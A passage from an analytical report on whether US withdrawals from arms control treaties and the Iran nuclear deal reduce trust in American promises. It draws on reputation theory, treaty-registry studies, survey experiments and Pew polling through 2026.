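| Very partisan president | −14.6 | −4.0 |
| Divided government | −8.7 | −4.0 |
| Democratic instead of Republican Congress | +4.1 | No significant effect |
| Democratic instead of Republican president | No significant effect | No significant effect |

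The party in the White House made little difference, but signs of division lowered confidence. A smaller version of the study in June 2025, after Trump had returned to office, gave broadly similar results among 1,590 people in the United States and Britain. One respondent thought polarization could make allies "worry about future shifts in leadership or partisan reversals".

The large effects on favourable views need some caution because the survey text defined a very partisan president as one with "extreme" beliefs, and few people will like a government described that way. The effects on trust in protection were much smaller. They were also smaller than the 7.6-point rise in trust when the imagined president's party matched the respondent's own politics. Some of what looks like a judgment of American reliability may be a preference for like-minded leaders.

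Webley-Brown and Sukin also measured trust in nuclear protection, not in restraint, and political division can affect the two differently. Respondents who disliked divided government mostly feared that it would act too slowly in a crisis. Slowness is a serious fault in a country that has promised to defend an ally, but it needn't weaken a promise to do nothing. A deadlocked Congress might even help keep a president's promise not to build a weapon by failing to fund it. A polarized public is more worrying for a promise of restraint, because it makes a future president more likely to undo what the current one has promised.

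None of these surveys covered Iran or Russia. A survey experiment in China and a study of how rival governments behaved after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol found no robust evidence that American division made rivals more aggressive. This is somewhat reassuring about deterrence, but rivals may still doubt that the next president will keep an agreement. In Argentina, Arias and Bassan-Nygate found that news of the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement had no meaningful effect on support for that agreement or for international law, but they did not ask whether Argentines would trust future American promises.

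### What a new president inherits

In Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith's theory of leader-specific punishment, a change of leader can repair the damage. Other states stop cooperating with a leader who has cheated and resume when somebody else takes office, so voters can recover the benefits of cooperation by removing the leader. Democratic leaders who want to keep their jobs therefore have more reason not to cheat than autocrats, who are harder to remove.

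This depends on voters missing the lost cooperation and blaming the leader for it, and loyal partisans may do neither. A new president also doesn't carry the blame for agreements his predecessor broke, but he may not feel bound by the ones his predecessor made. In a 2022 paper, Myrick accepts earlier findings that elections and checks on executive power make abrupt policy changes less likely in democracies than in autocracies, but argues that this advantage shrinks when the parties want very different foreign policies.

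Foreign concerns about American reliability may remain after a change of party because the American public stays polarized, according to *New cross-national survey data*, Peace Research Center Prague's announcement of Webley-Brown and Sukin's article.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly the risk of withdrawal adds up. Suppose the White House changes party with probability 0.5 at each election, and a president from the new party leaves a given agreement with probability 0.6. The chance that the US leaves at any one election is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the agreement survives one election with probability 0.7 and three with probability 0.7³, or about 0.34.

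A ten-year limit agreed in July 2015 had three presidential elections ahead of it. The White House changed party at all three.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats every change of party as equally likely to end the agreement, even one that returns the party that made the promise to power. If only the opposing party ever withdraws, and a president who has kept the agreement once continues to keep it, the chance that the agreement survives three elections rises to about 0.45.

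The three treaties do not fit the assumed 0.6 well. The ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties each survived three changes of party in the White House after being signed, and ended after the fourth. If the chance of exit at each change were 0.6, a treaty would survive three changes only about 6 per cent of the time. These are also treaties that the United States eventually left, so the risk for arms treaties in general was probably even lower. A former diplomat complained in a Carnegie Endowment (2020) publication that American "commitments expire at the end of each administration", which was a fair description of the JCPOA but not of the treaties.

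Republican presidents both signed and left all three arms control treaties, so those exits were not simple cases of one party undoing the other's work. Only the JCPOA fits that pattern, and the United States left it after the first change of party in the White House.

A pledge's odds of surviving depend heavily on how the opposing party views it. In the simpler version of the calculation, cutting the chance that a president from the other party withdraws from 0.6 to 0.2 raises the pledge's chance of surviving three elections from 0.34 to 0.73.

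## Do adversaries judge a state by its past actions?

A rival could start with the US withdrawals of 2002 to 2020 to estimate how long an American pledge would last. Political scientists have argued since the Cold War about whether governments judge one another by such records. Most of their evidence concerns resolve, so it applies only indirectly to pledges of restraint.

### Schelling's connected commitments

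The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that a state's commitments are interdependent. If the United States did not resist a Soviet probe in one region, Moscow would expect it to give way in others and would push harder there. In the strong version of this theory, how a state handles a territorial dispute with one country in Asia affects what another country dares to try in Europe. American presidents have acted on similar beliefs. In 1975, soon after the defeat in Vietnam, Gerald Ford responded aggressively to Cambodia's seizure of an American container ship, the *Mayaguez*, to show that the United States was still resolute.

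Schelling's theory had little evidence behind it at first. *Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) observes that the theory won acceptance through its clear logic and firm policy advice, and that its logic does not require the lessons of an old dispute to outweigh the facts of a new one. Researchers who later looked for evidence found surprisingly little. Ted Hopf reported that Soviet leaders did not draw conclusions about Europe or East Asia from US actions in less important regions. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found in 1977 that statesmen worry a great deal about what others infer from their conduct but seldom seem to make such inferences about their opponents.

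### Mercer: character or circumstance

In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), the political scientist Jonathan Mercer examined a series of crises before the First World War and concluded that a reputation for resolve is not worth fighting for. He gave a psychological reason, arguing that people attribute behaviour they dislike to the other side's character and behaviour they like to its circumstances.

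Adversaries can come to see a state as resolute, but rarely as irresolute. When a state backs down in a crisis, its adversary gets the outcome it wanted and attributes it to circumstances, perhaps an unready army or an unimportant stake, so it does not expect the same thing next time. When the state stands firm, the adversary dislikes the outcome and decides that the state is stubborn by nature. An ally that wanted the state to stand firm would instead blame a retreat on the state's character.

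Mercer's cases come from one period of European diplomacy. His argument also has a gap, because an explanation based on circumstances can still predict what a state will do. An adversary that thinks a government gave way because its army was unready will expect it to give way again while the army stays unready. *Militant Islam and the Futile Fight for Reputation* (2007) challenges Mercer more directly. It draws on militant Islamists' views of American and Soviet interventions since the 1980s, and disputes his claim that an observer won't think a state irresolute for doing what the observer wanted.

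Scholars usually count Mercer among the sceptics about reputation, but if his rule also applies to promises, it implies that a state loses an adversary's trust by breaking a promise and gains little by keeping one. Iran did not want the United States to leave the JCPOA, so it would attribute the exit to American character. Had Washington stayed, Iran could have attributed that to European pressure or some passing American interest. The INF exit would do less damage in Moscow if Russia wanted to be free of the treaty, as some American officials suspected.

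### Press: present power and interests

Daryl Press of Dartmouth College doubts that leaders in a crisis consider an adversary's past actions at all. Under his current calculus theory, they judge an adversary's credibility by whether it now has the power to do what it says and enough at stake to want to.

*What causes credibility?* (Press 2001) uses American and British archives to study three crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. The Soviet Union repeatedly made threats in those years and then backed down, yet Press found that its credibility grew. If past conduct governed credibility, Western leaders should have taken each new threat less seriously. American and British officials worried constantly about their own reputation while ignoring the Soviet record. In his study of the 1930s, Press found much the same among German leaders, who believed British and French threats when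 the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it favoured Germany.

In his 2005 book *Calculating Credibility*, quoted in The American Conservative's *The Politics of "Credibility"*, Press notes how odd it is that leaders take care to keep their own commitments but ignore whether their adversaries keep theirs. If he is right, presidents have spent money and lives trying to impress adversaries who did not judge them by their past actions.

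Press limited his theory, though, writing in another passage of the book, reproduced by Dartmouth (2014), that power and interests drive credibility "at least during crises". Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think the focus on crises biased his results. In their view, leaders have already used the adversary's record to judge what it cares about by the time a crisis begins. Leaders then debate newer information, such as troop movements and diplomatic messages, and have little reason to mention the record again.

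They illustrate this with Argentina's decision to invade the Falkland Islands in 1982. Argentina's foreign minister believed that Britain had preferred bargaining to force ever since the Suez crisis of 1956, most recently in Rhodesia. The junta concluded that Britain did not care enough about the islands to fight for them. But Argentine officials discussed this before the invasion. A historian who read only the records from the invasion to the arrival of the British fleet would find them talking about Britain's weak interest in the islands, and would miss that past British conduct had given them that idea.

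Press acknowledged that leaders using an adversary's history to assess its interests would count as evidence that reputation matters. His archival work mostly looked for leaders who cited past behaviour openly, so it was likely to miss this indirect influence. The work is still good evidence that a powerful state with a record of bluffing can make a credible threat.

### Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo: what happened to states that backed down

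To get around the lack of archival evidence, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied how states behaved. They used a data set of 2,332 militarized incidents between countries from 1816 to 2001, ranging from threats of force to wars, to test whether states that had backed down faced more challenges afterwards. They counted a state as having backed down if it yielded without using force.

A state that had yielded the year before was more than two and a half times as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. Some of that gap exists because some countries get into many disputes and so have more chances both to yield and to face challenges. The risk was still more than double after adjusting for this and for military power, distance, alliances and type of government.

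Countries that had not been party to the earlier dispute also seemed to take notice, but less. When the country that had won the concession was excluded, a recent retreat raised the risk of a challenge by about 60 per cent. The subject of the dispute mattered much more. A state that had yielded over territory the year before was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge. Yielding over other matters had a far smaller effect on territorial disputes, which could be due to chance. This supports a modest version of Schelling's theory, in which observers learn mainly from cases that resemble their own.

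The researchers also had to decide how long a retreat should count. In their main measure, a retreat has full weight in the following year, then loses a tenth of that weight each year until it reaches zero after a decade. If withdrawals from agreements lost weight on the same schedule, the ABM withdrawal would have stopped counting in 2013, and the JCPOA withdrawal would have 30 per cent of its original weight in 2026. The researchers assumed this schedule rather than measuring how long anyone remembers a retreat, but their main result also held with other schedules.

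The study's main weakness is that it has no data on what rivals believed. A state might yield and then be challenged again because of a lasting, visible weakness. Its rivals would then be judging its present condition, as Press says. The researchers partly addressed this with a test that compared each pair of countries only with itself over time, and the effect remained. But a weakness that appeared in a particular decade could still produce the same pattern.

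*The Credibility Myth Revisited* makes a broader version of this objection, arguing that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo did not measure reputation at all. The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. In a reply published by War on the Rocks, the same critic, a scholar of American threats, accepted that if "reputation" simply means a state's record of past behaviour, the American record probably does influence potential adversaries, but disputed the idea that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another.

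### What carries over to promises of restraint

A government deciding whether to believe a threat can count the other side's forces, watch them move and judge what is at stake. It has less current evidence for judging a promise of restraint, because the promise concerns what a state will choose not to do over many years, perhaps under leaders who have not yet been elected. Press's best reason for ignoring the past, that better current information is available, is therefore weaker for promises.

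Schelling wrote that the assurances that must accompany a threat are hard to demonstrate in advance except through "a long past record of abiding by one's own verbal assurances".

Power, the other half of Press's theory, also affects promises differently from threats. A strong state can more easily carry out a threat, but it can also more easily make new demands after the other side has given way. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro 2021) argues that American power makes American assurances harder to believe, and that a powerful state therefore needs a record of restraint more than a weak one does.

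In a March 2018 experiment, 1,028 Americans read about an imaginary crisis in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to islands that Japan administers, threatened action if Washington refused, and promised peaceful relations if it agreed. Some respondents read that China was militarily superior in the region, and others that the United States was. The scenario also varied China's past conduct. Some respondents read that China had honoured a deal with Vietnam over other islands for five years, and the rest read that it had pressed Vietnam for further concessions.

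On a five-point scale, the record of restraint raised belief in China's promise by about 0.34 points, and military superiority lowered it by about 0.18. Superiority raised belief in China's threat by 0.40 points, while the record of restraint had no noticeable effect on that belief. Respondents who read that China had kept its deal with Vietnam were also about 13 per cent less willing to resist China's demand. A state can apparently improve its reputation for restraint without weakening its threats.

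One past act changed respondents' minds, but the experiment made that easy. They were ordinary Americans, not officials of a rival government, and they knew almost nothing else about the imaginary China's intentions. The deal with Vietnam also closely resembled the one on offer. A government assessing the United States has far more information, much of it conflicting.

Cebul and colleagues also cite real cases of adversaries doubting American assurances. In the 1990s Tariq Aziz, one of Saddam Hussein's senior officials, told UN weapons inspectors that Iraq had no guarantee against an American attack even if it complied. One reason he gave was that "you hit us in the past". Aziz was bargaining, so he had good reason to say this whether or not he believed it. Thomas Christensen, a political scientist who studied Mao's decisions in the Korean War, argues that after American troops crossed into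 North Korea in October 1950, Mao dismissed later American promises of restraint. This is better evidence of what a leader believed, but the crossing was part of the same war, so Mao was judging current conduct at least as much as past actions.

Some statistical evidence also links kept promises to later benefits, though it comes from alliances. In War on the Rocks, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite research showing that countries that honour their alliance commitments attract more partners and get better terms. Their own study explicitly leaves open whether reputations for honesty and reliability spread as widely as reputations for resolve.

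Present interests still matter. A rival can consider what the United States would lose by breaking a pledge, and a rival that could retaliate quickly would have reason for confidence whatever the American record. But that calculation covers only current circumstances. To judge a ten-year pledge, the rival also has to guess how future American leaders will see their interests, and past withdrawals are among the few pieces of evidence it has.

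### The same act, different readers

In *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2020) reviewed newer books on the subject. They see growing agreement that reputation matters, but criticize researchers for concentrating on resolve and paying too little attention to the psychology of the person judging.

Observers often disagree about what an act reveals. Duck of Minerva's *Will Afghanistan Hurt U.S. Credibility?* (2021), an essay on a political science blog, points out that after the American defeat in Vietnam, Soviet officials did not all conclude that the United States would fail to defend its core interests. It adds that an observer could conclude from the withdrawal from Afghanistan that Joe Biden keeps his word, since he had campaigned on leaving, but also that his government was incompetent, given the chaos in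 Kabul.

One likely source of disagreement is how closely people think events are connected. Robert Jervis argued that the connections Schelling described exist largely in observers' beliefs, so an exit will affect the next negotiation more if the other side expects conduct to carry over. A survey published on Duck of Minerva in 2021 tried to measure that belief. The researchers asked about 3,000 Americans how strongly they agreed with four statements, including that cooperation on one issue makes cooperation on others easier and that a retreat in one place brings new challenges. International relations scholars responded to the same statements in a separate poll that April.

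The public also judged a hypothetical promise to lift sanctions on a dictatorship that gave up its nuclear programme. Among those who read that the United States was making the promise, people who saw events as strongly connected were more likely to support it and to say the country should keep it. The scholars judged a real case, Biden's indirect talks with Iran about returning to the JCPOA. Those who saw strong connections were less likely to support the talks, although about 70 per cent of the scholars were Democrats, who tend to favour the deal.

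The researchers suggest that the public was thinking about the future benefits of keeping a promise, and scholars about Iran's past deceptions. That is plausible, but the two groups answered different questions, and the researchers say the results do not show cause and effect. The scale also combines hopeful beliefs about cooperation with fearful ones about retreat, so two people with the same score might see the world differently. Still, the survey suggests that even if we know a person believes events are connected, we can't predict from that belief alone which lesson they will draw.

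### How much should one exit change a rival's mind?

A calculation with invented numbers can illustrate what is at stake in these disagreements. Suppose a counterpart thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the United States is a reliable state. It also thinks that a reliable state would leave an agreement the other side was respecting with probability 0.1, and that an unreliable state would do so with probability 0.5. The United States then leaves such an agreement. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives the counterpart's new belief:

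P(reliable | exit) = (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.07 / 0.22 ≈ 0.32

One exit has cut the counterpart's belief from 0.7 to 0.32. If the counterpart had been cheating, most states would leave, so we can assume probabilities of 0.6 for a reliable state and 0.8 for an unreliable one. The same formula then gives 0.42 / 0.66, or about 0.64, so the counterpart learns very little. How far the belief falls depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. An unreliable state is five times as likely as a reliable one to leave an agreement that the other side has respected, but only a third more likely to leave one that the other side has broken.

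Even the larger fall in trust matters less in practice than it seems to. Before the exit, the counterpart would have put the chance of the United States leaving a respected agreement at 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22, and afterwards it would put the chance of another such exit at about 0.37. That is a serious increase, but a deal that offered enough in return might still be worth making.

Much of the academic dispute is about which numbers to use. A supporter of current calculus theory might say that interests decide whether any state leaves, so reliable and unreliable states would both leave with a probability of, for example, 0.4. The belief that the United States is reliable would then stay at 0.7. Governments can also disagree over the numbers. Russia denies that it violated the INF Treaty, so if it reasoned this way it would apply the harsher figures to the American exit, while a NATO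 ally that accepted the American evidence would apply the milder ones. The result also depends on the starting belief. If a government saw only a 0.2 chance that the United States was reliable, its estimate would fall to about 0.05 after an exit from a respected agreement, a drop of only about 0.15 because it started with little trust.

### Three exits by one president

The calculation can be repeated for each exit only if the exits are independent, meaning that once we know whether the state is reliable, learning of one exit doesn't change our estimate of the chance of another. If they were independent, two exits from respected agreements would lower the belief from 0.7 to about 0.09. Exits by the same president don't meet that condition, so this figure doesn't apply to them.

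Suppose that a reliable state elects a president who dislikes international agreements with probability 0.1, and an unreliable state does so with probability 0.5. Such a president leaves every agreement he dislikes, and other presidents leave none. The first exit reveals which kind of president is in office and lowers an adversary's belief that the state is reliable from 0.7 to 0.32. A second exit by the same president leaves the belief at 0.32, because he would leave again whichever kind of state elected him. In practice, a second exit can also show that Congress and the courts again failed to restrain the president. Still, Trump's three exits in his first term should count as much less than three separate pieces of evidence about the United States. Bush's exit from the ABM Treaty adds more than a repeat exit by Trump, because a different president made the decision, although he came from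 the same party.

Research on resolve suggests that people only partly distinguish between a leader and a country. *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, 2018) reports two survey experiments, one about unnamed countries and the other about a crisis between the United States and Iran. Respondents thought a country was more likely to stand firm if it had done so before than if it had backed down. This effect was large even when a different leader had been in charge, and about 50% larger when the same leader was still in office.

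On those figures, a change of leader removes about a third of the effect of past conduct, and the rest stays with the country. But in Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's data on real disputes, a state that had backed down was no safer after the leader responsible had left office. Neither study tested promises, and there is some reason to expect adversaries to attribute treaty exits more to the leader. Renshon and colleagues found that respondents gave a leader's own record more weight when that leader had more influence over foreign policy, and an American president can withdraw from most agreements without anyone else's approval.

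While Trump was out of office, a rival could treat his first-term withdrawals as one man's decisions. American voters then elected him again in 2024 with those withdrawals on his record, which is new evidence about the country. It is fairly weak evidence, though, since few people vote for a president because of what he did to an arms treaty.

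## Do governments sign fewer agreements with a state that has left a treaty?

Treaty records show whether other countries kept joining agreements with a state after it left one. This is more direct evidence of how governments react to a withdrawal than research on threats, which is only suggestive.

*Damaged Relations*, by the political scientist Averell Schmidt, uses the UN's public treaty registry to compare countries still in a treaty with similar countries outside it after a state leaves. Over the seven years after an exit, the remaining members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with the state that had left than the outsiders did. The outsiders showed no clear reaction to the exit.

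### Counting exits and later agreements

The data cover 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010, which governments ratified 74,255 times and left 1,430 times. Many of these withdrawals upset nobody, as when the members of the Warsaw Pact dissolved it together in 1991, or when countries left the old GATT trade agreement as they joined the World Trade Organization. Schmidt excluded such cases and kept 572 unilateral exits, in which one state left while the treaty continued to bind the others. Because one exit makes others from the same treaty more likely, he analysed only the 222 first exits.

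For each country and year, he counted the treaties the country ratified that the leaving state already belonged to. In 1975 Canada ratified four treaties that the United States had already ratified, so its count for the United States that year is four. A fall in this number reflects the other country's choices, since the leaving state is already in the treaties.

He then used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in another. In his simplified example, two members of the abandoned treaty ratify an average of 1.5 treaties with the leaving state before its exit and 0.5 afterwards, a fall of 1. For four states outside the treaty, the average goes from 1 to 0.5, a fall of 0.5. The estimated effect of the exit is the difference between the two falls, or 0.5 fewer treaties per member. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced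 both groups equally, such as a worldwide slowdown in treaty-making.

The comparison works only if the two groups would have joined treaties with the leaving state at similar rates had it stayed. Schmidt therefore matched each member with up to five non-members that had joined treaties with that state at a similar rate over the previous four years. He also matched them on trade, national power and level of democracy.

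### A modest but lasting drop

The estimated drop in ratifications was 5.3 per cent one year after the exit and 9.8 per cent after four years. A typical treaty had about 25 members, each joining about 2.1 treaties a year with the state that was about to leave. At that rate, they would have made 368 ratifications over seven years. The average effect reduces that by 29, to 339, so the remaining members still made more than nine in ten of the expected ratifications.

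Schmidt tested whether members were already signing fewer agreements with the leaving state before it left, by dating each exit two years early, and found no significant drop before the real date. This suggests that exits were not merely a symptom of relations that had already soured. Leaving states themselves joined fewer treaties after an exit, but they did not avoid members of the treaty they had left more than they avoided other states.

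The effect is less consistent across periods. It is strongest after the Cold War, and in one version of the analysis there is no clear effect for exits before about 1980.

All but two of the 222 exits in the registry followed the treaty's own notice rules. Britain gave four days' notice instead of three months when it left an agreement on visas for refugees, and China gave none instead of six months when it left the International Rice Commission. The registry omits states that stop complying without formally withdrawing, and it doesn't record why states left, so the data cannot distinguish an exit that punished cheating from one that abandoned a compliant partner. Schmidt argues that his estimate is too low because the data miss the worst cases and include trivial ones. That is plausible for a major arms treaty, but his data contain only nine first exits from security treaties, too few to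 show it.

### Which exits did more damage

Members reacted more strongly to exits that attracted more public attention. Attention is hard to measure across decades, so Schmidt used four rough substitutes for it. The drop was larger when the leaving state was a major power, when the treaty had at least 20 members, when it was the charter of an international organization, and when the UN Secretary-General kept its records, which usually means a prominent treaty open to all countries. In a separate analysis, exits from treaties with fewer than 19 members had no statistically significant effect.

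After a state left an economic or security treaty, the other members also joined fewer human rights and environmental treaties with it, while exits from human rights or environmental treaties mostly reduced cooperation in those same fields. This is probably because a country that has cut its tariffs or limited its forces loses directly when a partner leaves, but another state's exit from a human rights treaty does it little harm.

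The spillover weakened when Schmidt removed treaties that covered both kinds of subject. It also comes almost entirely from economic treaties, which account for 121 of the 222 first exits. The spillover is therefore weak evidence that leaving an arms treaty would hurt cooperation on subjects such as trade or climate.

### France and NATO in 1966

Schmidt had few withdrawals from security agreements to count, and so examined one closely. In March 1966 President Charles de Gaulle announced that France would leave NATO's agreement on the status of allied forces. The alliance had to move its headquarters from Paris to Brussels, and the US defence secretary estimated the cost of moving American forces out of France at $175 million to $275 million.

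De Gaulle had signalled his intentions for years, and NATO had begun preparing in 1965. President Lyndon Johnson's administration told American diplomats to avoid recriminations and reprisals "no matter what the temptation", but officials were furious. When de Gaulle told Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, that American troops must leave, Rusk asked whether that included those buried in military cemeteries. Senior American officials then decided to press West Germany to demand tough terms for keeping French troops on its soil, and the German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, welcomed the idea.

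Outside the alliance, by contrast, the Soviet ambassador in Paris said that Moscow would be happy to sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty with France. Schmidt takes this as a sign that the Soviet Union did not doubt France's commitments. But Moscow had an interest in splitting NATO, and would probably have made the offer even if it did not trust de Gaulle.

From 1966, NATO members joined fewer treaties with France relative to other countries. The gap lasted until about 1970, the year de Gaulle died, and had closed by 1972. Many allies had blamed de Gaulle personally and expected to outlast him.

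In the wider data, the drop in agreements was about as large when the leader changed within six years of the exit as when the leader stayed. France may therefore be an exception, which gives defenders of American reliability less reason to hope for the same after Trump.

### Damaged relations or a bad reputation?

The drop in new agreements with a state that has left a treaty is clear only among the treaty's remaining members. If leaving gave a state a general reputation for unreliability, governments outside the treaty should become warier too, since exits are public. Schmidt attributes the difference to direct experience. Outsiders only learn of the exit, while members also lose the benefits of the leaving state's participation and are drawn into the dispute because they have to defend the treaty in public.

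He also tested two simpler explanations for the gap between members and outsiders. The first was that outsiders had not heard about the exits. In that case the gap should have been widest for small, obscure treaties, but it was widest for large ones. The second was that outsiders had cooperated so little beforehand that they had nothing left to cut. But the result hardly changed when he dropped the countries that had joined the fewest treaties with the leaving state.

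This is good evidence against the idea that one exit lowers everybody's trust by the same amount. It is weaker evidence about whether outsiders would trust the leaving state in a risky bargain, because a government can ratify a convention with a hundred members without relying much on any one of them. The count also leaves out the terms of each agreement, so it would not show whether a government still signed but demanded more up front, which is what critics of the American exits expect a prudent rival to do.

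After a major power left a treaty, states outside the treaty also seem to have joined slightly fewer treaties with that power. Schmidt mentions this dip in passing and does not test it separately, but it leaves open the possibility that a state as prominent as the United States suffers a wider loss of reputation when it leaves a treaty.

### How far the finding applies to the American exits

None of the four American exits is in the data.

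| Agreement | Rival governments that took part | Why the exit is not in the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ABM Treaty | Russia | Two-party treaty |
| JCPOA | Iran, Russia, China | Political commitment, and the exit came after 2010 |
| INF Treaty | Russia | Two-party treaty, and the exit came after 2010 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Russia | The exit came after 2010 |

Schmidt left out two-party treaties because the registry often doesn't show which side ended them, and because either side could be responsible for a later fall in cooperation. He thinks his theory could still apply to them.

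If leaving a treaty damages a state's credibility most with the other parties, the US withdrawals should have done the most damage with Russia, which took part in all four agreements. Iran took part only in the nuclear deal but lost far more when the US left. China also took part only in that deal, and North Korea took part in none of the four. The withdrawals are therefore a weaker guide to how China or North Korea will behave than to how Russia will.

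Based on the average result for outsiders, North Korea would be expected to react little. But a government considering giving up its nuclear weapons has much more at stake than one ratifying a convention, so it has more reason to study how the United States treated another country.

The reactions to the JCPOA exit appear to fit the theory. Schmidt notes that the remaining participants expressed disappointment and reaffirmed the deal, while Iran's president said that the United States had destroyed mutual trust. Japan, an outsider, said only that it would be discouraging if the exit made the deal hard to continue, and Australia's prime minister said that Trump had long promised to leave. But both countries are American allies, which could by itself explain their mild responses.

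Damaged relations also do not always prevent another agreement, as Russia showed by signing an arms treaty with Bush in 2002. Later changes in Russian cooperation are harder to interpret, because the war in Ukraine has damaged relations much more than any treaty withdrawal could.

Open Skies is the best candidate for a direct test because the other members stayed in it. A test covering the same seven-year span would need treaty records through 2026. Governments often register treaties late, which is why Schmidt stopped at 2010.

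### What happens to the agreement left behind

In *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law* (2024), Schmidt found that after a state left a treaty, the remaining members reformed that treaty more often but reformed similar treaties with comparable memberships less often. The second effect was larger, so withdrawals slowed the development of international law overall.

International organizations usually survive a departure. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, studied 532 organizations from 1909 onwards, with data up to 2020 in part of the analysis. They counted an organization as dead if its membership fell below three states, it held no full meeting for ten years, or it dissolved its secretariat. On average, withdrawals did not raise the risk of death. Exits by founding members did,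 while exits by economically powerful members were associated with survival, often because the organization reformed or the state came back. The United States is economically powerful and helped found many organizations, so the two findings suggest opposite outcomes if it leaves one of them. An organization can also keep meeting, and so count as surviving, long after it has stopped achieving much.

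Bakaki and Böhmelt, cited by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, found that a country that left an economic organization was less likely to conclude a bilateral trade agreement the following year. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (2025), a chapter of their book on withdrawal from international organizations, that membership constrains a state, so leaving can make both market analysts and other governments trust it less.

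States that leave organizations often return, according to United Nations University (2026), which advises the remaining members not to treat an announced withdrawal as final. A state can return only if the others keep the institution going, and the United States cannot rejoin the ABM or INF treaties because they are no longer in force.

*After Exit* (Heinkelmann-Wild 2021), which covers only the United States, counts 115 withdrawals from multilateral institutions between 1945 and 2020. Its broad definition includes decisions to stop funding a UN body and to abandon treaties the United States had never ratified, such as the nuclear test ban. Even so, the list shows that American exits began long before Trump. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, in 1984 under Ronald Reagan, and the UN's industrial development agency in 1996 under Bill Clinton.

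Heinkelmann-Wild found that an institution was more likely to withstand an American exit if other powerful states stayed and were willing to lead, or if it had strong resources and legitimacy of its own. After Trump left the Paris climate agreement, the remaining members even deepened its provisions. The JCPOA did much worse, although several powerful states stayed in. Heinkelmann-Wild expected other powers to have more trouble saving an institution if the United States remained essential to its purpose or worked against it from outside. Both conditions applied to the JCPOA because of US secondary sanctions.

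## Do foreign publics trust the United States less after its withdrawals?

Opinion polls suggest that the exits of 2002 to 2020 did little lasting damage to trust in the United States among the publics of its partners. In 2021, with all four exits complete and Joe Biden newly in office, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, asked people in 13 countries how reliable the United States was as a partner to their country. A majority in every country answered "very" or "somewhat" reliable. By 2026, with Trump back in office, only Japan, South Korea and Singapore still had such majorities.

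*Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of all three surveys. The table gives the percentage of respondents in each of eight countries who called the United States reliable, and the median for all 13 countries.

| Country | 2021 | 2022 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sweden | 62 | 83 | 31 |
| Canada | 68 | 83 | 35 |
| Germany | 72 | 83 | 39 |
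| Australia | 63 | 79 | 37 |
| United Kingdom | 72 | 82 | 49 |
| France | 65 | 62 | 27 |
| South Korea | 58 | 83 | 57 |
| Japan | 76 | 76 | 59 |
| Median of 13 countries | 68 | 79 | 39 |

Biden won this trust even though the United States stayed out of the JCPOA and the three arms control treaties. He did rejoin the Paris climate agreement. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 probably helped him, because it reminded Europeans why they wanted an American ally.

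The published series starts in 2021, so it has no figures from before the exits or from the years when Trump made three of them. The question also covers more than whether the United States keeps its agreements. A Pole or a South Korean who calls the United States a reliable partner may mostly be thinking about whether it would defend their country.

### Opposition to leaving agreements

In 2017, before Trump had left any of the agreements discussed here, Pew asked people in 37 countries whether they approved of several of his proposed policies, including withdrawals. Courthouse News reports that 72 per cent disapproved of withdrawing American support for major trade agreements and 71 per cent disapproved of withdrawing it from climate agreements. Pew found less opposition to leaving the Iran deal, though more people disapproved than approved.

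People may have cared less about the Iran deal because most of their countries had no part in it. That would fit the finding from treaty records that governments outside a treaty barely react when a state leaves. But people can disapprove of a policy without distrusting the country's word. They can think it foolish to leave a climate agreement and still expect the United States to keep its other promises.

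### Two falls and two recoveries

Since 2002, Pew has asked respondents whether the United States considers the interests of "countries like" their own when it makes foreign policy. The answers form a longer series, but they are only a rough substitute for trust in American promises. The table gives the percentage who answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount".

| Country | 2002 | 2007 | 2009 | 2013 | 2018 | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
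| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | 53 | 27 | 54 | 50 | 19 | 51 | 60 | 23 |
| United Kingdom | 44 | 23 | 42 | 40 | 27 | 38 | 49 | 26 |
| France | 21 | 11 | 34 | 35 | 18 | 31 | 30 | 10 |
| Canada | 25 | 14 | 32 | 30 | 18 | 34 | 37 | 18 |
| Japan | 36 | 35 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 48 | 50 | 27 |
| South Korea | 23 | 16 | 35 | 35 | 24 | 31 | 38 | 21 |

The figures track who is president much more closely than they track treaty withdrawals. Bush left the ABM Treaty in 2002, but the German figure was still 53 per cent that year. It fell to 32 per cent in 2003, when he invaded Iraq, and had recovered by Barack Obama's first year, although the ABM Treaty was never restored. Trump's first term is harder to interpret because Pew did not ask the question between 2013 and 2018, so nobody can tell how much of the fall came with his election and how much came after the JCPOA exit.

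Confidence in the US president also fell under Trump. Pew Research Center's *U.S. Image Suffers as Publics Around World Question Trump's Leadership* (2017) found that a median of 22 per cent across 37 countries had confidence in Trump to do the right thing in international affairs, compared with 64 per cent for Obama in his final years. In 2026 the median for Trump was 23 per cent across 36 countries, though the two lists of countries differ.

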